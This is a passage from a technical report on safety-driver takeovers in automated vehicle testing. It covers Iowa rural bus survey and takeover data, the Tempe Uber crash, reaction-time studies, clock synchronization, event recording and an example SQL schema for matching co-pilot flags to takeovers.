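In every phase, more riders thought the vehicles were reliable after the ride than before it. Trust also rose in every phase except the last, when the bus was most capable. The share of riders who thought automated vehicles were safer than manually driven ones fell from 50% to 41% in Phase 2, from 50% to 40% in Phase 4 and from 39% to 26% in Phase 6, but rose in Phases 3 and 5. Each phase had only 19 to 39 riders, so a few people could account for changes of this size.

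The survey's wording makes the answers harder to apply to the Iowa bus. It described a highly automated vehicle as one that knows its limits and "calls for the driver to take over when necessary". The bus rarely called for a takeover. The safety driver chose to step in about 87 times for each forced takeover. A rider could therefore trust the vehicle described in the survey and still think the bus needed close watching.

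Some survey answers differ sharply from the takeover record. In Phase 6, trust in automated vehicles to respond to traffic lights and signs rose from 75% to 100%, even though the crew took over seven times in that phase for an inappropriate response at a light. The safety driver may have stepped in so promptly that riders didn't notice, or riders may have been reassured that someone had stepped in. Trust in parallel parking fell from 92% to 67%, even though the bus parallel parked on 14 of 20 drives and failed on the others only because of vehicles in or near the space. Riders' trust is therefore a poor measure of how safely the bus drove. It is better evidence of whether people would use such a service, which takeover records don't measure.

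### Anxiety along the route

Riders also rated their anxiety before the drive and at nine fixed points on the loop: on Highway 6 in Iowa City, after the merge onto Highway 218, after the turn onto Highway 22, in Riverside, in Kalona, on a rural stretch of Highway 1, on the gravel road, on the unmarked paved road, and at an intersection on Highway 1.

Most people were calm most of the time, but a few were not, and the group averages don't show this. One rider in Phase 3 averaged 7.8 over the drive. In Phase 6, the highest averages came after the turn onto Highway 22 (1.18) and after the merge (1.16), compared with 0.67 before the drive. Both places involve fast traffic. The gravel road scored lower, although it seems a more obvious source of worry.

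The safety driver also often took over at the turn onto Highway 22. In Phase 4, the bus completed the turn under automation on four out of ten drives, and riders' average nervousness rating there was 1.5. In Phase 5, it never completed the turn under automation, and the average was 0.47, the same as before the drive. Automation may have made the Phase 4 riders more nervous, but each phase had different riders, and the Phase 5 group was calmer everywhere.

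Comparing ratings under manual and automated driving can mislead as well. In Phase 2, riders gave the merge an average of 1.3 when the safety driver did it and 1.0 when the bus did. Carney found that the bus typically merged more abruptly than a human, so the lower average doesn't show that it merged more gently. Safety drivers left the automation on when they thought it was safe, so more of the manual merges were probably in heavy traffic. In Phase 1 the comparison was barely possible, because riders gave seven of the nine ratings while a person was driving.

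Unlike takeovers, the ratings show how a stretch of road feels when nothing goes wrong, but they miss whatever happens between the nine places. If the bus braked hard a mile before the next rating, the rider might have calmed down by then.

Wristbands could help with this because they record continuously. Every rider and safety driver wore one that measured blood volume pulse and the electrical properties of the skin. Heart rate variability, which comes from the pulse signal, tends to fall under stress. The researchers recorded ten minutes of baseline data before each drive, but the phase reports do not analyze any of it and leave the raw data for others. Happiness, anger and fear can all raise the skin signal, so an analyst would have to match each rise with the video, the flags and the rider's own ratings.

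### What safety drivers said

The safety drivers answered a survey right after each drive. In Phase 6, they reported being comfortable with the automation on highways, on city streets and in parking lots on 90% of drives, and on gravel on all drives. They also voluntarily took over about 13 times per drive. These results are compatible because the survey asked whether drivers were comfortable *using* the automation, and a driver who knows where the bus makes mistakes can be comfortable supervising it.

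Their worries eased over the project. They were extremely concerned about unexpected situations confusing the system after 61% of drives in Phase 2, 31% in Phase 3 and 15% in Phase 6. But only three people answered in each of those phases, and one of the three in Phase 2 did not drive in Phase 3. With so few people, replacing one can affect the percentages as much as a change in the software.

That driver, whom Carney calls Driver 3, had driven campus buses and was the only one of the three to report discomfort with the automation on highways and during the merge. Driver 3 also used the automation less on the main highways, averaging 12.9 miles on drives where it did not drop out, compared with 16.9 and 16.1 for the other two. Driver 3 let the bus merge by itself on three of five drives, while Driver 1 did so on five of six. The numbers are too small to prove much, but they suggest that a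 survey can help an analyst interpret a log, since an uneasy driver may use the automation for fewer miles and in easier conditions.

### How reliable the human record is

Late flags are hard to match to the right event when events come close together. In the invented log from the previous section, the driver took over at 87.8 seconds and again at 97.7. Suppose the co-pilot was busy and pressed the flag at 101 seconds. A program that looks back 15 seconds finds both takeovers, and one that looks back five seconds finds only the second, even if the co-pilot meant the first. A better display would list recent mode changes and let the co-pilot attach the flag to one of them.

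A program can find missing takeover flags by comparing them with the log, since each takeover should also appear as a change of mode. Events without a takeover have no such check. One option is to have a second person review the video without seeing the co-pilot's flags, and then to estimate how many events both people missed. If the co-pilot found *a* events, the reviewer found *b*, and *c* of them were the same, the estimated total is

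*N* = *a* × *b* / *c*

Suppose the co-pilot flagged 40 events, the reviewer found 30, and 24 were on both lists. The reviewer found 24 of the co-pilot's 40, or 60%. If the reviewer's 30 are also 60% of all events, the total is 50, and the co-pilot missed about 10. This method assumes that one person's chance of noticing an event does not depend on whether the other noticed it. But both will see a pedestrian in front of the bus, and both may overlook a slight drift, so the true total is probably higher.

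Crew members also need to agree on what to flag. The Iowa flags for "vulnerable road users" in Phase 4 include 18 vehicles parked on the shoulder and 19 objects in the road. Phase 6 has no entry for parked vehicles but has 27 encounters under "other". These flags rose from 6.3 per drive in Phase 5 to 13.9 in Phase 6. The rise could have occurred because more people are outdoors in May than in January or because a co-pilot had a broader idea of what to flag, and the totals are not enough to separate these effects.

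Flagging also depends on working equipment. On one drive in Phase 2, a researcher hit a power switch behind the seat without noticing, and the co-pilot's display went dark. The crew cut the drive short because the co-pilot could no longer monitor the automation. If they had continued, someone reading the record might have mistaken the missing flags for good driving.

Survey answers are limited by memory. A safety driver who answers one question about a 47-mile drive has to sum up dozens of moments, and a bad one near the end may count for more than it should. On three of Driver 3's five drives, the automation lost its planned path and was unavailable for much of the route, and Carney thinks this may explain some of the answers. The survey cannot show whether Driver 3 disliked how the bus drove or was annoyed that the automation kept becoming unavailable, but a voice note recorded at the time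 could have shown which.

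## What safety drivers catch and miss

A voluntary takeover appears in the log only if the safety driver notices or suspects a problem and acts on it, so the number of logged takeovers depends partly on the driver.

### Four outcomes

| Outcome | What happens | What the log of mode changes shows |
|---|---|---|
| Needed takeover | The driver prevents a crash or other harm | a takeover |
| Precautionary takeover | The driver takes over, but the vehicle would have coped | a takeover |
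| Missed hazard | The vehicle does something dangerous, and the driver reacts too late or not at all | nothing, or a takeover that came too late |
| Harmful takeover | The driver's own braking or steering creates a danger | a takeover |

An analyst can't tell needed takeovers from precautionary ones using the log alone, because the difference depends on what the vehicle would have done if the driver hadn't taken over. Harmful takeovers are easier to find because the vehicle keeps recording its motion, but the analyst has to check the data from after the mode change. Hazards the driver missed are the hardest to find because the log often has no event to search for, and they make the takeover rate look better than it should.

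Google reported 69 takeovers that its drivers initiated in California between September 2014 and November 2015. According to Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, Google simulated what would have happened if the driver had not taken over and found that 13 of the 69 cases would have ended in a collision. It considered the other 56 important for safety too, for reasons such as misread traffic lights or a failure to yield to pedestrians. The count excludes takeovers that safe operation did not require. Drivers could also take over for comfort, so the share of all takeovers that prevented a collision was probably well below 13 in 69.

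One takeover can also fit two of the categories. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, describes an earlier incident in which an oncoming vehicle entered the lane of an Uber test vehicle. The safety driver took over, steered away and hit a parked car. The takeover caused a crash but may have prevented a worse one.

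### Reaction times

The California reports also provided some of the first data on how fast safety drivers respond. Of the seven companies that reported for 2014–2015, only Google and Mercedes-Benz gave exact times. The others that reported times gave only upper limits, such as "less than one second". For takeovers after system failures, Dixit and colleagues found average response times of 0.83 seconds at Google (165 takeovers) and 0.84 seconds at Mercedes-Benz (487 takeovers). The standard deviations were 0.53 and 0.90 seconds, so some drivers probably took much longer than the average.

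These times run from the alert to the moment the driver had manual control. They leave out the time a driver needs to notice a problem when there is no alert, as is usual in a voluntary takeover. If a vehicle drifts toward a cyclist, the log can record when the driver turned the wheel but not when the driver first saw the danger.

Dixit and colleagues also found that reaction times grew longer as companies drove more miles, and that manual disengagements correlated with automatic ones (0.73 by month). They attribute both patterns to trust, suggesting that drivers relax as the system improves and step in more often after it fails. That is plausible, but the data contain no measure of trust. Differences between companies may also explain the correlation more simply. Google averaged about 1.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles and Mercedes-Benz 980, so combining their data could produce a strong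 correlation even if no driver changed their behavior.

Later research gives a much wider range of takeover times. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites a 2019 analysis of 129 studies, which found that takeover time depends on the urgency, the time available, the type of alert and what else the driver is doing. It also cites a 2017 study in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent. The 0.83-second average describes trained test drivers responding to an alert, so it would be a mistake to apply it to people in general.

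### Takeovers on ordinary roads

Wang and Zhou's own study covers Level 2 driver assistance, not an ADS. They collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models, partly from their own drives around Tampa and partly from volunteers. In about two-thirds of the recordings, the car's factory system was driving and openpilot only recorded the data, while openpilot was driving in the rest.

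To find dangerous cases, the researchers started with 5,781 takeovers at speeds above 3 meters per second (about 7 miles per hour). They selected those with signs of trouble, such as very hard braking or a sudden turn of the steering wheel, and reviewed 749 by hand. In 323 of these (43.1%), the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 122 there was a sharp curve, and in 82 another vehicle cut in suddenly. A case could fall into more than one category.

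The 43.1% is a share of the reviewed cases, not of all takeovers. The study also doesn't show that 13% of takeovers (749 of 5,781) are dangerous, because several selection rules pick out the most extreme 2% of cases however safe the driving was.

In 97 of the 323 rapid-closing cases, the recorded data did not match the video. The vehicle ahead was missing from the data, appeared late, or was recorded with the wrong position or speed. The driver could see a danger that an analyst would not find by searching the sensor log, much as the Iowa crew could see oncoming traffic that the icy lidar missed.

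A separate part of the study covers what happens after a takeover, using time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before.

This may sound as if most takeovers made things worse, but a good takeover can produce the same result. With a gap *s*, a closing speed *c* and a braking rate *b* relative to the vehicle ahead, the time to collision starts to rise only when

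*b* > *c*² / *s*

In the example above, that means braking at more than 3.3 meters per second squared. A driver who brakes at a steady 2 meters per second squared still avoids the collision with 5 meters to spare, but the time to collision first falls from 3.0 seconds to about 2.2. An analyst looking for harmful takeovers should therefore check whether the driver braked late, braked too weakly, or endangered someone else, and not only whether the time to collision fell.

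Wang and Zhou also fitted a model to how drivers braked after takeovers and compared it with what the assistance had done just before. The assistance was more likely to switch off when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than the model predicted for a human. This effect did little to help them predict takeovers, but it fits the idea that people step in when the car drives differently from how they would. That can happen well before any real danger, so it would produce many precautionary takeovers.

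Wang and Zhou acknowledge that their data can't show what would have happened if the assistance had stayed on. Their drivers also differ from safety drivers, who have special training and company instructions on when to intervene. The percentages may therefore not apply to safety drivers, though the braking formula does.

### Attention when failures are rare

People are poor at watching for rare failures. The NTSB cites studies of air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring in which operators paid too little attention to automation that usually worked. This problem, called automation complacency, tends to increase as the system improves. The NTSB also found that inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to two crashes of cars with Level 2 driver assistance, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018.

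The Iowa safety drivers took over about every four miles in the last phase, so they had frequent reminders that the bus made mistakes. By late 2015, Google reported about 0.18 disengagements per 1,000 miles, or one every 5,600 miles. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is more than 180 hours of driving, or about 46 four-hour shifts. Google's drivers also took over for less serious reasons, which may have helped them stay alert. Still, a safety driver could work for weeks without seeing a serious failure and then have a second or two to respond to one.

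### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV with Uber's own automated driving system, and the safety driver was its only occupant.

The driver had to monitor the road and the ADS, keep both hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. She also had to flag unusual events on a tablet in the center of the dashboard, which took one or two touches while the vehicle was moving. After each takeover she initiated, two icons appeared for ten seconds. She could choose "Critical" if the situation had been potentially hazardous, or "Autonomy" if she had taken over for a less serious reason, usually because the ADS had done something odd. This quickly separated needed takeovers from precautionary ones,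 but it relied on the driver's judgment just after she had taken over.

Uber had put a co-pilot in each vehicle to watch the software and flag events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, it gave both jobs to the safety driver, which allowed it to run more vehicles. Uber argued that the tablet had made flagging simple enough for one person. The NTSB concluded that the change gave the driver more to do and removed a safeguard, since a second person might have seen the danger or reminded the driver to watch the road.

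NTSB pieced together the last seconds from the vehicle's data and an inward-facing camera:

| Seconds before impact | ADS | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | driving at about 44 mph | looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | radar detects the woman and the software labels her a vehicle | looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | the label keeps changing between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | looking down |
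| 1.2 | predicts a collision but holds back braking for one second | looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | looking at the road |
| 0.02 | disengages | turns the wheel |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. The one-second delay was meant to prevent hard braking for false alarms. Uber relied on the safety driver to handle real emergencies during that second, but the vehicle gave no alert when the delay began.

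The driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down toward it for 34% of the time the vehicle was moving on public roads, including 23 glances in the last three minutes. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and respond in time to prevent the crash. It named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors.

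A takeover log alone would have given a very different impression, showing only two takeovers in the last 20 minutes. In the first, the ADS warned that it was disengaging, and the driver took over three seconds later. She flagged the event and switched the automation back on after ten seconds. The second came after about 19 minutes of automated driving, when she turned the wheel. The ADS reported no sensor or system failure on the trip. The program described earlier in this report would label the last takeover "human", or "unclear" if it treated the final alert as a handover request.

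The reaction time would have been even more misleading. The driver took control 0.18 seconds after the alert, more than four times as fast as the average in the California data. She had looked up before the alert sounded, so she was probably reacting to seeing the woman. Measured only from alert to takeover, her response was far faster in the fatal emergency than in the routine disengagement 19 minutes earlier.

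The warning signs would not have appeared in the log either. On her first lap of the route, about 23 minutes before the crash, the driver looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same section of road. Nothing happened, so those seconds would have counted as trouble-free driving. The camera recorded this, but Uber's supervisors rarely checked the video, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed video of this driver before the crash.

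After the crash, the driver told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the impact, but its data showed she had not touched it since the earlier takeover. Flag records can therefore help investigators check what a driver was doing even when they contain no flag for the event.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour. It put a second person back in each vehicle to flag events and watch the road. It also removed the one-second delay, left Volvo's emergency braking on during automated driving, and modified the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed.

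### Injuries that may leave no takeover

A safety driver can also get hurt while the ADS stays in control. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) describes workplace injury data that TechCrunch obtained from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Sudden braking and swerving caused at least 24 injuries, including whiplash and sprains, to test drivers at the robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox in 2024 and 2025. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*.

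Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that their vehicles braked hard when the software wrongly detected something in the road. If the vehicle then kept driving itself, the log of mode changes would not show the braking. One driver described the whole system shutting down and the vehicle braking abruptly, even at high speed. The log should show this as a disengagement, but it would not show any injury from the braking.

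Safety drivers may be injured even when the software has made no mistake. One Waymo test driver took 175 days off work after the vehicle braked hard for children in its path. Braking may well have been the right decision, so an engineer who looked only for driving errors could miss the event. In another case, a rapidly turning steering wheel caught a driver's hand and bent it. Safety drivers often keep their hands close to the wheel to take over quickly, which may make this kind of injury more likely.

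These figures come without the number of miles or hours driven, so they cannot show how common such injuries are. They are another reason for developers to have the software mark hard braking and fast steering automatically, since those marks can be matched to injury reports by time.

Preventing these injuries can conflict with preventing crashes, because braking more readily may hurt more people inside the vehicle, but delaying braking to confirm a hazard may hurt people outside it, as in Tempe. Uber reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms after it removed the one-second delay, but that result comes from driving at 25 miles per hour or less.

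### Training, shifts and monitoring

Shortly after the Tempe crash, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry program affiliated with SAE International, published the main industry guidance on safety drivers (AVSC 2019). The guidance is voluntary and covers tests of Level 4 and 5 systems. The consortium recommends that candidates have held a license for at least three years, have no serious driving violations in the past three, and pass a drug test, a background check and a basic driving assessment. It also advises interviewers to look for people who are interested in the technology but expect it to fail.

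Training starts in the classroom and moves to a closed course, where candidates practice emergency maneuvers while driving manually. They must pass a written exam and a driving test before they learn to supervise the ADS. They then study each sensor's strengths and weaknesses, how to tell whether the automation is on, and which situations the system can't handle. This should help them take over before a situation becomes dangerous, so better training could increase the number of precautionary takeovers.

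AVSC recommends at least two people in the vehicle during early testing, with a clear division of work, though either should be free to raise a concern. It also warns that safety drivers have to stay vigilant for longer as failures become rarer. A developer that removes the co-pilot once the system is working well is therefore doing so just as it gets harder for the safety driver to stay vigilant.

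SAE International's J3018 (2020), a guide to testing prototype systems on public roads, also covers Level 3. The 2020 revision added material from the AVSC guidance and upgraded the document from an information report to a recommended practice. J3018 applies only to safety drivers inside the vehicle.

Limits on working hours vary between developers. Before the Tempe crash, Uber allowed up to ten hours of driving, with a break after at most four and a half. Afterward it limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. The Iowa project allowed only one drive a day. Shorter shifts reduce fatigue, but they alone would not have prevented the crash, because the driver had been driving for about 45 minutes that evening and NTSB found no evidence that she was tired.

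Monitoring the driver's attention addresses that problem more directly. Uber's new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away from the road for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. The NTSB considered the camera system and the return of the second crew member a first step toward fixing the company's weak oversight.

If a developer stores the times when the driver looked away alongside the takeover log, an analyst can separate supervised miles from unsupervised ones and search the unsupervised stretches for missed hazards. J3018 gives no guidance on collecting or keeping data about the safety driver's performance, although it includes reminders to respect privacy laws and to record enough for a crash investigation. Each developer therefore has to decide whether to keep attention data with the takeover log.

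## Timestamps, event buffers and databases

A record of where the safety driver was looking is useful only if an analyst can match it to the takeover log by time. The main computer, the drive-by-wire controller, many of the sensors, the co-pilot's tablet and any wristbands on board each have their own clock. The clocks have to be synchronized, or the analyst has to know how far apart they are.

### What a timing error costs

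At 65 miles per hour, a vehicle covers about 29 meters a second, so a 250-millisecond clock error shifts an event's recorded position by about 7 meters. That can put a takeover on the wrong side of a crosswalk. A co-pilot who presses the flag button two seconds late marks a point about 58 meters too far along the road.

Small clock errors can also reverse the order of events. In the invented log used earlier, the driver pressed the brake at 87.6 seconds and the mode changed to manual at 87.8. If the clock that stamps the brake messages is 250 milliseconds fast, the brake press appears at 87.85, after the mode change. A program that searches the second before the change for a cause then finds nothing and labels the initiator "unknown".

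A constant clock error is easy to correct if two devices recorded the same event. If video shows the driver's foot reaching the brake at 12.40 seconds and the pedal sensor registers it at 12.65, the clocks differ by about a quarter of a second. Correcting for drift requires at least two such comparisons, one early in the drive and one late.

### Setting the clocks

An ordinary quartz clock can drift by about 20 parts per million, which is 0.14 seconds over a two-hour drive or 1.7 seconds over a day. Vehicles correct this drift with time from satellites or another computer.

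A satellite receiver has to calculate the exact time to find its position, so it can supply time accurate to well under a millionth of a second. In a tunnel or under a roof, it can lose the signal and must rely on its own clock until the signal returns. *AV Data Recorder and DSSAD Hardware*, a set of design notes, suggests marking records from these periods so that nobody trusts their timing by mistake. Programmers also have to know which time scale they are using. GPS time has been 18 seconds ahead of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) since 2017 because it ignores leap seconds. At 65 miles per hour, confusing the two misplaces an event by more than 500 meters.

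Computers on a network can use the Network Time Protocol (NTP). One computer sends a request at time *t*₁, a second receives it at *t*₂ and replies at *t*₃, and the first receives the reply at *t*₄. Each computer reads its own clock. The first then estimates how far it is behind the second:

offset = ((*t*₂ − *t*₁) + (*t*₃ − *t*₄)) / 2

Suppose the four times are 10.000, 10.270, 10.271 and 10.041 seconds. The offset is (0.270 + 0.230) / 2, or 0.250 seconds. The formula assumes that messages take equally long in both directions. Here the two messages spent a total of 40 milliseconds in transit, so if nearly all of the delay was in one direction, the estimate would be wrong by almost 20 milliseconds. The Precision Time Protocol reduces this error by having the network hardware timestamp each message as it passes, and can keep clocks within a microsecond of each other.

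*Automated Driving Systems (ADS) for Rural America Demonstration Data Management Plan (DMP)* (Cable, Ahmad and colleagues, 2020) describes a plan to run NTP from the Iowa bus's main automation computer and connect external sensors to it "where possible". The timestamps in the vehicle's own log were to be the master clock for each drive. That is enough to match a takeover with a flag even if the master clock is wrong, but matching the log with outside records, such as a traffic signal's or a phone's, requires the master clock to be accurate.

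If a computer sets its clock back by a quarter of a second during a drive, the log can show two events in the wrong order. It is safer to set the clock before the drive and then correct it by running it slightly faster or slower.

### Three times for one observation

Even with perfect clocks, one observation has several possible timestamps. Suppose a lidar beam hits a cyclist at 50.00 seconds. The software takes 110 milliseconds to recognize the cyclist, so the detection reaches the recorder at 50.11. The disk is busy and doesn't save it until 50.40.

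| Time | Example | Used to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 50.00 s | where the cyclist was, and when |
| Arrival | 50.11 s | when other programs could have known |
| Writing | 50.40 s | whether the recorder was falling behind |

The delay varies. Carney notes that the Iowa bus could process lidar data in under 100 milliseconds in most situations but sometimes took longer at busy intersections, where many of the takeovers happened.

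Logs rarely keep all three times. The original ROS recorder stamps each message with the time it arrived at the recorder. Many messages also have a header with an earlier time, usually that of the measurement, but some have no header. In *semantics of time timestamp in rostopic echo p from bagfile*, a question on a robotics forum, a user found that the two times for one message differed by 1.9 seconds and asked whether this was the delay. The difference equals the delay only if both times come from the same clock or from synchronized clocks. Otherwise it also includes clock error, which can't be separated from the delay using one message.

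In April 2024, ROS began recording when each message was sent as well as when it was received. MCAP, an open format for logs of timestamped messages, also has separate fields for the sending and recording times. If the sending time is unavailable, the recorder must put the recording time in both fields, so a delay of exactly zero often means the delay is unknown. MCAP also lets the user choose the clock's starting point, so one file may count from 1970 and another from the moment the robot was switched on.

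Foxglove, a program for viewing robot logs, plays recordings back in order of log time. Since 2025, users have also been able to plot data by another timestamp, such as the header timestamp, which Fennec (2025) recommends in *Announcing* for removing time skew. Someone watching the playback and someone reading the plot can therefore disagree about whether the driver braked before the alert.

### Recording everything or only the disengagements

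The Iowa project recorded continuously. The 20 drives of Phase 6 produced between 79 and 90 gigabytes each, about 1.7 terabytes in total, or 1.8 gigabytes per mile. At that rate, a fleet of 100 vehicles each driving 150 miles a day would record about 27 terabytes a day.

An event buffer uses much less space because it continually overwrites old data and saves its contents only when a trigger, such as a disengagement, occurs. NVIDIA documents one example, the black-box mode of its recording tool. The tool records each drive in a series of folders and deletes all but the last three. If automated steering or speed control disengages, the tool preserves the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after. That minute spans two or three folders, depending on when the disengagement happened.

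The storage savings depend on how often the vehicle disengages. The Iowa bus averaged 13 takeovers a drive in Phase 6, so a buffer like NVIDIA's would have kept up to 13 minutes of each drive. At Google's rate in late 2015, it would have kept about one minute per 180 hours of driving. A buffer saves the most space when a system rarely disengages, but it then keeps almost no record of that system's normal driving.

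An archive of these clips has several other gaps:

- It has no miles without a disengagement, so nobody can calculate a rate from it.
- It misses hazards to which nobody reacted. In Tempe, a buffer triggered by disengagements would have erased the video of the Uber driver's long look away from the road on her first lap.
- It can cut off slow causes. When the Iowa bus drifted onto the rumble strips, a separate camera system had been measuring its distance from the lane lines, and Carney could follow the drift as the satellite positioning got worse. Thirty seconds might not reach back to where the trouble began.
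- It depends on the trigger. NVIDIA's recorder finds disengagements by looking for messages from Dataspeed's drive-by-wire kit. If those messages stop, it has no reason to save anything.

Using the co-pilot's flag button as a second trigger would fill some of these gaps. With 30 seconds of history, the recording would still include the event if the co-pilot pressed the button ten seconds late.

Apollo's *Smart Recorder* continuously records small messages, including the vehicle's position and the chassis message that contains the driving mode, so it keeps a record of every takeover and every mile. It records camera images and lidar point clouds only for a set time around scenarios that the developer has defined. Engineers therefore have to define a scenario before it happens. If they decide in June to collect every encounter with a turkey, they can't recover the images from May.

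### From raw log to database

A raw log is a sequence of messages in roughly the order they arrived. MCAP files can include an index with the earliest and latest recording times in each block of data, which lets a program jump to one moment without reading the rest. Finding every takeover on gravel over 86 drives would still mean opening 86 files, while a database can find them all in a single search.

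Under the Iowa plan, the bus writes its data to a removable solid-state cartridge. After the drive, someone moves the cartridge to a workstation in the garage. Software there looks for new files, calculates a checksum for each and copies them to university storage, which keeps a second copy in another building. A script then reads each log and loads it into the database, along with the exports from the wristbands and surveys. It stores video as separate files and puts only links in the database.

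Cable and colleagues also planned to keep the raw logs and number each version of the script. If someone later finds that the script misread the mode field, the team can correct the script and rebuild the database from the raw logs.

Ahmad and Carney (2024), in *Data Sharing from ADS Testing on Rural Roadways in Iowa*, show the main tables of the database:

| Table | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Drive | drive number and phase |
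| Chassis | driving mode |
| Best pose | latitude and longitude |
| Markers | the co-pilot's flags, with their positions |
| Weather | a description of the conditions |

Every table except the drive table has timestamps. A central table links them, and each of its rows points to one record from each of the others. The software chooses records from the same drive with the nearest timestamps. An analyst can then look up the weather and position at each change of mode without handling five sets of timestamps. On the project's website, a timeline of each drive shows disengagements and co-pilot flags as separate points, so a user can look for one without the other.

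The record nearest in time to an event is sometimes the wrong one. If the weather sensor fails at noon, the nearest weather record to a takeover at 12:40 is 40 minutes old, and the database will return it unless someone has limited the time gap. The nearest record may also come from after the event. An engineer who wants to know what the software had detected when the driver braked needs the last record before the braking, even if a later one is closer.

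*field test tool*, an open-source project for robot trials, instead uses one row for each stretch of travel in a single operating mode. The exposure is then the total length of the automated rows, and a manual row that follows an automated one marks a takeover.

### A small schema and a query

The example below, written for the PostgreSQL database system, has four tables. It measures time in seconds from the start of the drive.

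```sql
CREATE TABLE drive (
    drive_id         integer PRIMARY KEY,
    start_utc        timestamptz NOT NULL,
    time_zone        text NOT NULL,   -- America/Chicago
    software_version text NOT NULL,   -- code and settings
    map_version      text NOT NULL
);
CREATE TABLE takeover (
    takeover_id integer PRIMARY KEY,
    drive_id    integer NOT NULL REFERENCES drive,
    at_s        numeric NOT NULL,     -- seconds from start
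    initiator   text NOT NULL         -- human, system, ...
);
CREATE TABLE flag (
    flag_id  integer PRIMARY KEY,
    drive_id integer NOT NULL REFERENCES drive,
    at_s     numeric NOT NULL,
    kind     text NOT NULL,           -- takeover, road user, ...
    reason   text                     -- from the voice note
);
CREATE TABLE survey_answer (
    drive_id  integer REFERENCES drive,
    person_id integer,
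    stage     text,                   -- before or after
    question  text,
    answer    text,
    PRIMARY KEY (drive_id, person_id, stage, question)
);
```

The survey table has no time column because each answer about trust is about a rider and a drive rather than a single moment. If the table stored submission times, nearest-time matching would link each answer to whatever happened last, probably parking. Riders gave the anxiety ratings at known places during the drive, so those ratings need a table with a time or location.

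Joining survey answers to takeover records repeats each answer once for every takeover on that drive, so an answer from a drive with 13 takeovers appears 13 times. An average over the joined table therefore gives the most weight to riders whose drives had the most takeovers. Counting the takeovers for each drive first, and then joining the counts to the answers, avoids this.

This query looks for the flag that belongs to each takeover:

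```sql
SELECT t.drive_id, t.at_s AS takeover_s,
       f.at_s AS flag_s, f.reason
FROM takeover AS t
LEFT JOIN LATERAL (
    SELECT flag.at_s, flag.reason
    FROM flag
    WHERE flag.drive_id = t.drive_id
      AND flag.kind = 'takeover'
      AND abs(flag.at_s - t.at_s) <= 15
    ORDER BY abs(flag.at_s - t.at_s)
    LIMIT 1
) AS f ON true
ORDER BY t.drive_id, t.at_s;
```

For each takeover, the query finds takeover flags from the same drive within 15 seconds and keeps the nearest one. The results include takeovers with no matching flag because the query uses a `LEFT JOIN`.

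The invented log has takeovers at 87.8 and 97.7 seconds, and suppose the `takeover` table stores them separately. The co-pilot flags the first at 94.0 with the reason "van cut in" and the second at 103.0 with "drifting right". The query returns this:

| Takeover | Flag chosen | Reason shown | Correct reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87.8 s | 94.0 s | van cut in | van cut in |
| 97.7 s | 94.0 s | van cut in | drifting right |

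The first flag is 3.7 seconds from the second takeover, and the correct flag is 5.3 seconds away. The query therefore matches the van flag to both takeovers and drops the steering drift flag without an error message, so an engineer would see two problems with vans and none with steering.

Accepting only flags pressed after the takeover fixes this case, but if the co-pilot forgets to flag the first takeover, the flag for the second can still match both. A better program uses each flag only once, starting with the pairs closest in time, and lists any unmatched flags and takeovers for a person to check. This still goes wrong when the co-pilot's delay is longer than the time between takeovers. No matching is needed if the co-pilot has already attached each flag to a takeover on the display.

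### Versions, maps and time zones

The `drive` table has four fields marked `NOT NULL` that are easy to leave out, and the Iowa project shows why software and map versions belong there. On one drive in April 2023, the bus received messages from the simulated stopped school bus but did not stop, although it had handled these encounters in the previous phase. Carney found that engineers at the contractor, AutonomouStuff, had accidentally overwritten the logic for them in the settings of Apollo's planning software. They restored it for later drives. Without a version recorded for each drive, the failure would look random. The version also has to cover settings files, since the error was in one.

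Maps also change. During Phase 6, the team corrected a wrongly defined traffic light in the map, lowered the speed limit in downtown Kalona from 15 to 10 miles per hour, and widened a parking lot on the map so that the bus could enter without reversing. Takeovers at one of these places could fall because of a map edit, even if the driving software had not improved.

The time zone matters when records come from different devices. Iowa is six hours behind UTC in winter and five in summer. If the wristbands export UTC and the survey software exports local time, a script that always subtracts six hours from the UTC times would align the records in January but be an hour off in May. The date can also differ. A takeover at 9:30 p.m. on May 3 in Iowa happens at 2:30 a.m. on May 4 in UTC, so a search by date might miss it. Storing the start time in UTC with the name of the time zone avoids both problems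 and distinguishes the two hours that begin at 1 a.m. when clocks go back in the fall.

### Gaps in the data

A database should have a table listing the start and end of each gap in the data, so that users can tell "no takeovers" from "no data", though finding the gaps is harder than listing them.

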